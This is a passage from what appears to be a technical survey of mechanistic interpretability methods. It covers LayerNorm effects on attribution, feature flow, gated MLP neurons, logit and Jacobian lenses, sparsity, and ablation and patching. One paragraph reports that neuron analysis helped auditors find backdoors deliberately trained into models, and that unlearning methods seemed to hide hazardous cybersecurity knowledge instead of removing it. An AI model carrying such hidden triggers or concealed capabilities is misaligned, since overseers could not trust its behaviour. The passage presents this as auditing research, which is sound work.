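Here S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ is the divisor after it. In the example, S/S′ is about 1.18, so the change is 0.48 − 2.12 = −1.64, and 2.7 − 1.64 = 1.06 as before. The first term is proportional to the entire old value, so a slight change in the divisor can matter when that value is large. For a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.3.

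Rushing and Nanda found that the divisor does tend to shrink. They looked at one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it had its largest direct effects. The divisor fell on all of these tokens when they set the head's output to zero, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its average, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with the head's output on unrelated text. The choice of baseline therefore also affects the scale of everything else. They estimated that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair, the tendency of a model to compensate for an ablated component.

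Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. For each head, they calculated its contribution to the logit of the correct next token with the divisor fixed. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recalculated the divisor and measured how much the logit actually changed. The two numbers differed by 49% of the average size of the actual change, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant divisor, which made them slightly less accurate. In the one they tested, the error was zero, as it must be when the divisor is constant.

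The fixed-divisor contributions account exactly for the value the model computed, but using them to predict what would happen without a component introduces an error. Baroni and colleagues measured this error only for heads and logits, so it could be larger or smaller for features in middle layers.

Attribution with a fixed divisor misses nearly all of the effect of some neurons. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which write large vectors that raise or lower all the logits by about the same amount. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an attribution with a fixed divisor gives these neurons almost no influence. But their vectors also make the residual stream larger, which increases the divisor, shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the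 top three confidence neurons with their averages, the original model's predictions got worse, but those of the model with the constant divisor didn't change. The constant divisor may not explain the whole difference, because ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons' effect.

### How often features are carried and how often they are new

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) also tried to sort SAE features across all of Gemma 2 2B into carried and newly written ones. For each feature in the stream after a layer, they looked for the SAE feature with the most similar write direction in each of three places: the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. A feature with a close match only in the earlier stream had probably been carried forward. A feature with a close match only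 in the attention or MLP output was probably new, and one with close matches in both the earlier stream and either output had probably been modified.

They then checked which of the matched features were active on real text. In roughly the first six layers, many features had no active match, so their origin was unclear. After layer 18 of 26, a smaller share of features came from the MLP, and most came from the preceding residual stream.

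This method finds matches using only the dictionaries' weights, but the similarity between two write directions does not measure a contribution. In the identity, a contribution is an activation multiplied by a dot product with the target's *read* direction, and the similarity score uses neither. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured the MLP's contribution more directly. They ran the SAE on the residual stream after the layer, then again with the MLP's output subtracted, and took the difference in each feature's activation.

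They used this to find candidate triples, each made up of a feature carried into the layer, a feature in the MLP's output and a target feature after the layer. They counted a triple as strong if removing the MLP feature changed the target by at least two of the target's standard deviations. In one layer of Pythia-160M they found 38,125 strong triples. In 88.0% of them, neither earlier feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target, so matching by similarity would have missed them. The figure was 53.6% for Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates.

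Similarity therefore seems to be an unreliable guide to where a feature came from, though the Pythia figure may overstate the problem. The SAEs in that experiment keep only a fixed number of the largest activations on each token. Removing one MLP feature can move a target feature into or out of that set by changing the activations of other features, even if the MLP feature contributed nothing to the target.

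Droste and colleagues also removed carried features and measured the change in the MLP's output. Removing the carried feature strongly affected the MLP feature in 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. These pairs were not a random sample, but they illustrate the limits of dividing a feature's value into carried and written parts, since the MLP often writes something because of what the stream carried in.

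### How many earlier components a neuron depends on

A single neuron can receive tens or hundreds of thousands of contributions. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) tested how many are needed to predict the neuron's activation. (FFN stands for "feedforward network", another name for an MLP layer.) They split each neuron's pre-activation into contributions from the embeddings, all earlier neurons and attention dimensions. An attention dimension is one coordinate of the vector that an attention layer assembles before its last matrix multiplication. Like a neuron, it scales a fixed write direction.

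They ranked the earlier components for each target neuron by a relevance score:

relevance = (r · w)² × variance of (activation / S)

Here r is the target neuron's read direction and w is the earlier component's write direction. For a given pair, r · w is constant, so the score is the variance of the component's contribution across a sample of text. Researchers can calculate this score for every pair without training anything.

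The score implicitly uses the average as its baseline, so a component that always contributes about the same amount scores low. Suppose that in the worked example the activation's standard deviation is 0.2 for neuron A and 1.0 for neuron B. A's score is 0.81 × 0.04, or about 0.03, and B's is 0.16 × 1, or 0.16. B ranks well above A, although A's contribution on the example's token was three times as large.

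To test the ranking, Knittel and Pfister kept the top-scoring components and the embeddings, and replaced every other component's activation with its average. They took the divisor from the unmodified run and changed only the inputs to the neuron under study. They did this for every neuron in four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They computed the averages and variances on one part of the MiniPile text collection and took the test passages from another.

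They used the AUROC (also called AUC) to measure how well the masked pre-activations separated cases where the neuron's real activation was above 0.5 from the rest. With only 5% of the earlier components kept, the AUROC was above 0.9 in most layers. The masked and real pre-activations were also strongly correlated, particularly with 10% or more kept. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, results were noticeably worse in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. In the first layer of the models, keeping 1% was nearly enough, because those neurons' inputs depend largely on the embeddings, which the test always keeps.

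A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has more than 40,000 upstream components, so 5% of them is still over 2,000. Fewer matter on any one token because most neurons are inactive. Knittel and Pfister's results barely changed when they also masked all but the most active 15% or 5% of earlier activations. In their example, keeping 10% of neurons when 5% are active leaves about 0.5% contributing. For a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, this would be around 170 earlier neurons, if relevance and activity are unrelated.

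Comparisons with simpler rankings, in the middle layer of each model, suggest that the weights provide most of the information:

- **Random selection** gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86, even with 25% of the components kept.
- **Variance alone**, which gives every target neuron the same list, did markedly worse than the full score.
- **Alignment alone**, which ranks by the size of r · w, nearly matched the full score in GPT-2 Small, Large and XL. GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B benefited visibly from adding the variance.

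Small errors in each neuron could still add up and ruin the model. To test this, Knittel and Pfister applied the masks to all neurons in all layers at once and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. Masking a random 25% of the connections raised perplexity noticeably, while masking the least relevant 25% barely changed it.

The relevance score lost its advantage over variance alone when too few connections were kept. The advantage disappeared between 10% and 5% kept for GPT-2 Small and Medium, at around 15% for Large and XL, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The test was harder for Qwen because its gated neurons have two read directions, and the masks applied to both. Among the GPT-2 models, the larger ones needed a larger share of their connections, so the 5% figure may not hold for models hundreds of times their size. Knittel and Pfister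 leave open whether the result extends beyond 1.5 billion parameters or to models trained to follow instructions.

They also stress that their test shows only that the components they kept are enough to reproduce a neuron's activation approximately, not that all of them are necessary. A shorter list might do as well, and some of the components they masked might carry the same information as those they kept. Perplexity is also an average over all text, so it might not reveal damage to a particular ability.

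Another weakness of the score is that it is computed for each component separately. If one component regularly removes what another has written, both contributions vary a lot and score highly, though their sum may hardly vary.

### When one component erases what another wrote

Such cancellation does occur. Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that transformers do a kind of clean-up, which they called "memory management". This would be useful because a transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has dimensions.

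Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of attention heads removing an earlier head's output in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model. They tracked the output h of one first-layer head in the residual stream x using the projection ratio (x · h)/(h · h), which is 1 if h is fully present in the stream and 0 if it is absent. The ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90.7% of h.

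The researchers then hid the first head's output from the erasing heads but left it in the stream. The ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in a normal run. So the later heads were responding to the first head's output, not writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

The identity remains correct when this happens, but its terms are easy to misread. Janiak and colleagues chose four tokens whose logits the first head appeared to raise, and wrote prompts that made each token the natural continuation. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to attribution, the head raised the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". But when they fed the head unrelated text instead, its apparent contribution stayed the same. The head wrote a vector that favoured "bottom" regardless of the prompt, and later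 heads removed most of that vector.

Measuring the contribution relative to its average would have caught this, because a constant contribution then disappears. Adding the first head's contribution to those of the components that erase it would also have caught it. Across a sample of training text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the difference between the model's top two predictions.

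This was one head in one small model, but cancellation has since turned out to be common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the stream in seven families of open-weight models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4 in places. If two outputs have the same length and a cosine similarity of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first. The outputs of layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The effect was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so four of the five models that Knittel and Pfister tested come from a family without it.

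To check that the later layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output up or down before the later layer read it. The later layer's opposition grew or shrank roughly in proportion. That layer almost completely reversed the change along some of the directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly, but increased it by about half along others. The researchers propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

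A feature's value right after a layer may therefore not last. A trace that stops there can credit a neuron with writing something that the next layer removes. Measuring the value again one layer later helps detect this.

MLPs seem to do most of the erasing, since their outputs oppose those of both the preceding attention layer and the preceding MLP. Rushing and Nanda found that a small set of neurons does this erasing, and that the set varies from prompt to prompt. Neurons whose write directions oppose their read directions are obvious candidates. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) looked for such neurons in 12 models and found that they tend to appear in late layers, while neurons that reinforce what they detect dominate the early-middle layers. But the corrections that Patrawala and colleagues observed are strongest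 in the first two-thirds of the layers, so these neurons probably don't explain all of the erasing. Counting neurons by their weights ignores how often each one fires, and a few very active neurons could do much of the erasing. Several neurons could also cancel a direction together even if none of them reads that direction and writes its opposite.

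## How an MLP neuron reads from and writes to the residual stream

A neuron's contribution to a feature is its activation times a fixed dot product. After a trace identifies a neuron, we still have to explain why its activation had that value and how the rest of the model uses its write direction.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2021) made this split familiar by likening a neuron to an entry in a lookup table. The read direction is a key that the layer compares with the stream, and the write direction is a value that the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the match. The description of values still fits current models, but the description of keys needs some revision because most of these models give each neuron two read directions.

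### The gated neuron

In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, a neuron takes two dot products with the normalized stream x̂, passes one of them through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the results:

g = r_gate · x̂

u = r_up · x̂

activation = σ(g) × u

The neuron adds activation × w to the residual stream, where w is its write direction. Its two read directions are rows of the gate projection and up projection matrices, and w is a column of the down projection matrix. In Llama and Qwen, the activation function σ is SiLU, defined as σ(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)). Gemma uses GELU, which has a similar shape. SiLU is almost equal to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero, though not exactly zero, when g is strongly negative.

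| Gate value g | Up value u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.57 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 3 | −0.43 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.43 |

So a strong activation normally needs a positive gate value (an "open" gate), and the up value then sets the sign.

A single gated neuron can compute a conjunction that a ReLU neuron can only approximate. Suppose one earlier component writes only along the gate direction and another only along the up direction. If either is absent, the activation is zero, however strong the other is. Activations collected over a corpus often aren't enough to distinguish this multiplicative gate from an additive unit with a threshold, but the weights can help. The dot products of each component's write direction with r_gate and r_up show whether it feeds one side of the product or both. If both components feed both sides, one of them at double strength may activate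 the neuron without the other.

The product also complicates attribution, because it doesn't split into separate contributions from earlier components the way the gate and up values do. For example, suppose component A adds 1 to the gate value, B adds 2 to the gate value, and C adds 3 to the up value. Treating σ(g) as g, the activation is 3 × 3 = 9. Removing A lowers it by 3, removing B by 6, and removing C by 9. These add up to 18, twice the activation, because every part of the product depends on both a gate contribution and an up contribution and is counted once for each. Halving them gives 1.5, 3 and 4.5, which sum to 9, but each number is then only half the effect of removing that component.

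Normalization also affects these neurons more, because it divides both dot products by the same number. A strong activation therefore scales roughly with the inverse square of that divisor. If an ablation shrinks the divisor from 1 to 0.85, the activation grows by a factor of about 1.38 even if nothing else changes.

### Why one neuron acts as two units

When the gate is wide open, the activation is close to g × u, and a little algebra gives

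g × u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

Here u + g is the dot product of the stream with r_up + r_gate, and u − g is its dot product with r_up − r_gate. If u is close to g, the second square nearly vanishes and the neuron adds a positive multiple of w. If u is close to −g, the first square nearly vanishes and the neuron adds a negative multiple of w. A square can't tell a vector from its opposite, but the gate can, because it has to be positive. That leaves two units:

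- The **positive unit** is active when the stream points along up + gate, and it writes +w.
- The **negative unit** is active when the stream points strongly *against* up − gate (that is, along gate − up), and it writes −w.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* derives the same two directions from the gradient. With the gate open, the activation changes fastest along u × r_gate + g × r_up, which is proportional to up + gate or up − gate when u and g are equal in size. The gradient stays close to one of these directions even when u and g differ somewhat in size. For example, if the two read directions are perpendicular and equally long, and u is three times g, the gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with up + gate.

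Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction. Strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common, and few occurred with the gate closed. The approximation gets worse as the gate value approaches zero, where SiLU is closer to g/2 than to g, so the two-unit picture describes only strong activations.

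A neuron's two units, one for each sign of its activation, write in opposite directions but don't necessarily have opposite meanings. When its activation is positive, the apology neuron in Gemma 3 27B promotes "apologize" and related words. The tokens it suppresses most include "Pension" and the fragment "érm", which have no obvious theme. The two units' read directions aren't opposite either, and they are perpendicular whenever the gate and up directions have the same length, so the units can respond to unrelated things. A researcher who describes the neuron without separating the signs may call it polysemantic for this reason alone.

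### Putting a write direction into words

A write direction is a list of thousands of numbers, and the easiest way to interpret it is to see which tokens it promotes. The logit lens does this by treating an intermediate vector as if it came from the last layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the standard version, which applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to the residual stream and ranks the tokens. At the last layer, this gives the model's actual prediction. For a neuron, researchers multiply the write direction w by the unembedding matrix and read both ends of the ranking, because +w promotes the tokens at the top and −w promotes those at the bottom.

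The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same directions as the last one, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. Only the last layers have to write in a form the unembedding can use, while a neuron in layer 5 may write information for a neuron in layer 9 to read. An earlier fix, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer so that its readout matches the model's final output. But a map trained to predict the output won't necessarily show the steps that lead to it. On prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step.

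*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures what later layers do with a vector, on average. A small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t shifts the final-layer stream at t and every later position. The Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities. The researchers averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts resembling pretraining text:

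J_ℓ = average of ∂(final stream at t′) / ∂(stream at layer ℓ, position t), for t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix, J_ℓ, per layer. To interpret a write direction w, one computes W_U J_ℓ w, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, and ranks the tokens as before. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

A two-dimensional example shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Suppose the unembedding vector for "boat" is (0, 1) and a neuron writes (1, 0). The logit lens gives "boat" a score of 0. Suppose also that later layers typically respond to each unit in the first coordinate by adding 2 to the second. The J-lens's averaged Jacobian then turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), which gives "boat" a score of 2. The first coordinate is still 1 because the stream carries the original vector forward. If later layers typically erased the vector instead, as the layer-to-layer corrections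 in the previous section suggest they sometimes do, the J-lens score would shrink while the logit lens score stayed the same.

The lens averages Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes what a vector generally makes the model likely to say with how the model uses it in that prompt. The average may misrepresent a neuron that fires only in a narrow context, such as legal contracts, because later layers may not respond there as they do on average. The lens is also a first-order approximation, so it may be inaccurate when a strongly active neuron makes a large change to the residual stream.

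### What the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether J-lens directions affect the model's output. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction in its activations for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". They also split each concept's full vector into a part made from at most 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

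The lens therefore seems to find the small part of a vector that matters for what the model can report. This makes it useful for studying what a neuron makes the model say, but less useful for studying everything the neuron writes, since the rest of the vector may matter for other computations.

Another of their experiments suggests that the J-lens can miss a property the model is using. They showed the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared among the top J-lens tokens. It did appear when they asked for the part of speech, though the model had used the property both times. Likewise, a neuron that writes "the subject is singular" could be essential for choosing "has" over "have" even if its lens readout is uninformative.

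The J-lens also works mainly with concepts that are single tokens, and its readouts from early layers are poor. Barez and colleagues put its most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth. The J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens quite useful in practice, though less reliable in earlier layers.

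Two refinements followed within months. The R-lens, meant to make early layers more readable, computes the Jacobians with layerwise relevance propagation, a modified backward pass that replaces the plain derivative at some steps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced the J++ lens to deal with positions whose gradients are so noisy that they corrupt the average. It groups each layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines these Jacobians into one matrix per layer, using learned weights that mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though they present this as an early result.

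By the end of November 2026, the logit lens had enough variants for mischief (2026) to draw a family tree of them in *the logit lens zoo*. The post defines a lens loosely, requiring only that its output be "maybe causally relevant". A list of tokens is therefore a hypothesis about what a neuron does, and testing it requires changing the neuron.

### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret what neurons in open-weight models add to the residual stream, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They designed these experiments to address the three observations that had discouraged researchers from studying neurons.

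Earlier work on polysemanticity mostly examined whether the inputs that trigger a neuron are related. Shone and Dunlap examined whether what a neuron adds to the residual stream is coherent, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that fires on both apologies and seat belts has unrelated triggers, but it adds the same vector each time if its activation has the same sign.

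The "John" neuron looks polysemantic judging by the passages that activate it, but it has one simple job judging by what it writes to the residual stream. It contributes the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool and the Gospel author.

The sign of the activation also matters. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. A lens applied to w would rank "John" near the bottom, and a researcher who read only the top of the ranking would describe a vector that the neuron never writes in any significant amount.

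What a neuron writes can't be derived from what it reads, or vice versa. Knowing that a neuron fires on password crackers and Gospels isn't enough to predict that it writes "John", and knowing that it writes "John" isn't enough to predict when it fires, because the name also appears in many other contexts and the model may have other neurons for those. In a trace, the read side explains why the neuron was active on this token, and the write side explains how that activity affected the feature.

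The 1% figure counts cases, so it doesn't directly measure the share of neurons that ever write a mixture. A lens that mainly identifies single-token concepts could also miss a second concept that has no token of its own, like the grammatical properties above. The figure is still strong evidence that neurons rarely write two unrelated *nameable* concepts, which is quite different from what many researchers expected in 2023.

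The second result was that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A vector written in layer 10 stays in the stream, where neurons in every later layer can read it. If the direction for a concept changed completely at each layer, later layers would have to keep translating what earlier layers wrote. A mostly shared set of directions avoids that. These directions may still match the unembedding imperfectly until late in the model, so this result is compatible with the logit lens's trouble in early layers. A description of a write direction therefore remains useful for tracing beyond the layer that produced it, though a particular trace might run into exceptions.

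Shone and Dunlap agreed with part of the old objection as it applies to facts, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and they contribute to it through several readable paths. These two findings are compatible. Suppose a correct answer leads its nearest rival by 6 logits, with twelve neurons each adding 1 to that lead and other components subtracting 6. Removing any five of the twelve leaves the correct answer ahead, so no single neuron is necessary, but a researcher can still read what each one adds.

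How much this helps depends on what "related" means. For a question about John the Ripper, neurons for passwords, hacking and first names would all be related. Finding them shows which subjects the model drew on, but doesn't by itself explain how it reached the right answer. Explaining that requires finding a circuit, a set of connected units that accounts for a whole task. Arora and colleagues found such circuits among neurons.

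In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used the read side of neurons to detect harmful text and the write side to steer the model. They chose the neurons by their top passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts, without any labelled examples. As detectors, which depend only on when neurons fire, the neurons generally did better than keyword search and similarity search but usually worse than trained classifiers. As steering vectors, which depend only on what neurons write, they changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

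They also compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons before fine-tuning. Researchers had deliberately trained hidden behaviours into some of these models, such as backdoors that respond to a particular trigger. Fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining, and looking at the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They then examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge through backdoor-like mechanisms rather than remove it.

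### How many activations matter

A large model has too many neurons to examine them all on every token. Tigges and colleagues measured how many can be ignored in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each forward pass, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, for example, it would rise by 0.058, which would raise perplexity by about 6%.

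The 92.2% figure counts only neurons in the few experts that Qwen3.6 selects for each token. These experts have 4,096 neurons between them in each layer, and the test kept the strongest 320 (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). It also left on a separate "shared" expert, which runs on every token. The shared expert in the related Qwen 3.5 has 512 neurons. If Qwen3.6's is the same size, the test left 832 of 4,608 neurons running in each layer, or 18% rather than 7.8%.

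The result also came from one model, so inneratom-ai tried to reproduce it in 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The post allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed still rose, by a factor of about twenty within Gemma 3, because larger models have many more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons, so 21.5% is roughly 287,000 neurons for every token.

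Whether this counts as sparse depends on the purpose. The falling share helps the argument that most of a model's activity on a token is dispensable, but the rising number matters more to a person or program that has to read the remaining neurons. Tracing one feature requires far fewer of them, since most have little to do with any given feature.

Tigges and colleagues also looked at sparsity in individual neurons and found that most of a neuron's downstream influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This fits the two-unit picture, in which a neuron has a positive unit and a negative unit, each active on a few per cent of tokens, and activations in between have little effect.

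### Grouping a neuron's firings into modes

The passages that make a neuron fire strongly may do so for several different reasons. To count these reasons, Tigges and colleagues sorted the firings by mechanism. For each firing, they traced which earlier neurons drove the activation and how later neurons used the output. They then clustered these small circuits and called each cluster a mode. Grouping the passages by topic instead would make the count depend on what the researcher considers one topic.

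Most neurons had either one mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest. The others had only a few important modes. One neuron in the appendix is mainly a "Colorado" neuron but has a rare "Tornado" mode. Its circuits are a better test of whether these are separate functions than any link a reader might find between the words, such as their shared ending or the fact that Colorado has tornadoes. Whether or not two uses look related, they belong to one mode if the same earlier neurons drive the activation and the same later neurons respond to it, and they are separate functions if the circuits differ.

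A model can use one vector for two purposes, even though the neuron adds w in both cases, because later neurons read the whole stream, not just w. Suppose the neuron adds 2 along a shared direction, and a later weather neuron fires only if the combined total along that direction and a "storm" direction reaches 3. On a passage about Denver, the total is 2 and the weather neuron stays off. On a passage about a storm, other components add another 2 and it fires. The context resolves the ambiguity, with a little interference when the total is close to the threshold.

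The count of "a few" modes depends partly on how finely researchers choose to divide the circuits when clustering them. Any errors in the attributions also carry over into the clusters. Still, the method replaces a judgement about what words mean with one about causes and effects, which is what a trace needs. A researcher who knows that a neuron is in its Tornado mode can stop looking for upstream neurons about American states.

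### What stays mixed, and what weak activations may carry

Some neurons remain polysemantic even on this account, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge. Shabalin and Piotrowski give a concrete case. They asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found no neuron in layer 22 dedicated to the colour. Instead, three polysemantic neurons were active together. Each also fires on other things, so a description of any one of them would be a poor guide to what the model was representing. Transcoder features at the same layer combined between two and four neurons into cleaner units for "red". When the researchers looked only at the activations of a neuron that coincided with such a feature, these formed a distinct cluster, well separated from its other uses. (How far such features reflect the model's own computation is a separate dispute.)

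This example comes from a single prompt, but it shows a kind of representation that is hard to capture by describing neurons one at a time. "Red" was represented by the combination of neurons that were active at the same time. A trace can still account for it, because the three neurons' contributions to a "red" direction add up like any others, but the label of the neuron that contributes most is not enough to explain it.

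Weaker activations are harder to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept respond to other concepts, but at different strengths. Each concept's activations formed a distinct distribution, often close to a bell curve, with little overlap between them. An activation of 4 might then mean something different from an activation of 12. The neuron writes the same vector in both cases, scaled by its activation, so a later neuron would have to detect the difference in scale. One threshold is enough to pick out the high range, but picking out a middle range takes at least one more unit to cancel the response at higher activations. The distinct ranges show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

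Many weak activations can also add up to a large effect. If each of the 3,776 neurons per layer that Tigges and colleagues silenced contributed 0.01 in magnitude to some feature, the total would typically be around 0.6 with random signs, but nearly 38 if the signs all agreed, far more than any single strong neuron contributes. The small rise in loss suggests that agreement on this scale is uncommon for features that matter to ordinary prediction. But average loss, like perplexity, can hide damage to a rare ability. Part of Tigges and colleagues' sparsity analysis covers restoring reasoning with "double-negative activations", presumably the small positive values that arise when the gate and up values are both negative.

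Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only strong activations, although they were convinced from informal investigation that weak activations, and patterns spread over several tokens, can be at least as interpretable. The practical safeguard for a trace is to sum the contributions of all the neurons below the cutoff and report the total alongside the contributions of the named neurons. If that total is large, the strong neurons don't explain the feature's value, even if they are easy to interpret.

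## Measuring causal effect with ablation, patching and gradients

To find out what the model would have done without a particular neuron, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation, let the model finish its computation and compare the new output with the original. Dividing a feature's value into contributions doesn't show this. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so researchers usually estimate each neuron's effect with gradients and run the experiment only on the most promising candidates.

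### Choosing a replacement value

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to 0 so that the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. But *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a neuron's activation is usually about 5, later layers have adapted to a stream that contains about 5 times its write direction. Removing all of it can put the stream in a state that never occurred in training, and that alone may make the output worse.

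Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this deletes only the information that varies across the dataset. Suppose every text in the dataset stops just before a verb, and half of them have plural subjects. Mean ablation then removes the subject's number but keeps the fact that a verb comes next, so a researcher can study subject-verb agreement without disrupting the model's more basic grammar. Mean ablation over random web pages would remove both pieces of information.

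Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another text, usually a random one, and averages the results over many such texts. This can give a different answer from mean ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all texts and 10 on the rest, and a later unit outputs the amount by which that activation exceeds 6. Mean ablation sets the activation to 5, a value that never occurs, and the later unit outputs 0. With resampling, the later unit outputs 4 half the time, for an average of 2. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled choice, because every replacement value occurred naturally.

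*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes another replacement value, the neuron's most common activation, because activations often have one prominent peak. For gated MLP neurons whose activations are mostly close to zero, this is nearly the same as zero ablation.

When a researcher ablates many neurons at once, no choice of replacement values guarantees a state that real text would produce. If a thousand neurons each take their activation from a different random text, each value is realistic on its own, but probably no text would produce that combination.

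### Swapping activations between paired prompts

Activation patching is more selective than random resampling. The replacement comes from a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect, such as "The secretaries near the cars" instead of "The secretary near the cars". A suitable metric for this pair is the logit of "has" minus the logit of "have". The effect of a component is

effect = metric on the original prompt − metric with the component's activation taken from the other prompt

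If the metric falls from 4 to 1 when a neuron takes its activation from the plural prompt, the neuron's effect is 3.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, distinguishes "noising" from "denoising". Noising puts an activation from the altered prompt into the normal run to show which components must be intact for the behaviour to occur. Denoising puts an activation from the normal prompt into the altered run to show which components are enough to restore the behaviour.

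The direction of patching matters when components are redundant. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to make the model output "has". Noising one of them changes nothing, because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the right verb. If the model needs both neurons, noising either one breaks the behaviour, and denoising only one doesn't restore it. A researcher who patches in only one direction can miss such components.

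Swapping activations between similar prompts usually keeps the model closer to its normal states than ablation does. It can still create contradictions, such as a residual stream in which some neurons' outputs encode a singular subject and others a plural one. The result also depends on how the two prompts differ. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different corruption methods and metrics can lead to different conclusions about the same model. It recommends replacing tokens with similar ones and gives tentative evidence that some other corruptions make the model behave abnormally.

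### Following one route

Patching a neuron measures its influence along every route to the output. Path patching isolates one of them. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes the procedure, which for the route from a neuron through one attention head goes as follows:

1. Run the model normally and store its activations.
2. Run it again with the neuron's activation replaced, and store the head's new output.
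3. Run it normally once more, but replace the head's output with the one from step 2.

Any change in the final output comes from the neuron's influence on that head. Step 3 deliberately creates an unnatural state in which the head behaves as if the neuron had changed, while the rest of the model behaves as if it hadn't.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study subject-verb agreement in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b. They changed a neuron and measured the effect, then repeated the change while holding the input to one attention head at its original value. The part of the effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head. By the end of training, most of the neurons involved either fed into the head or received input from it.

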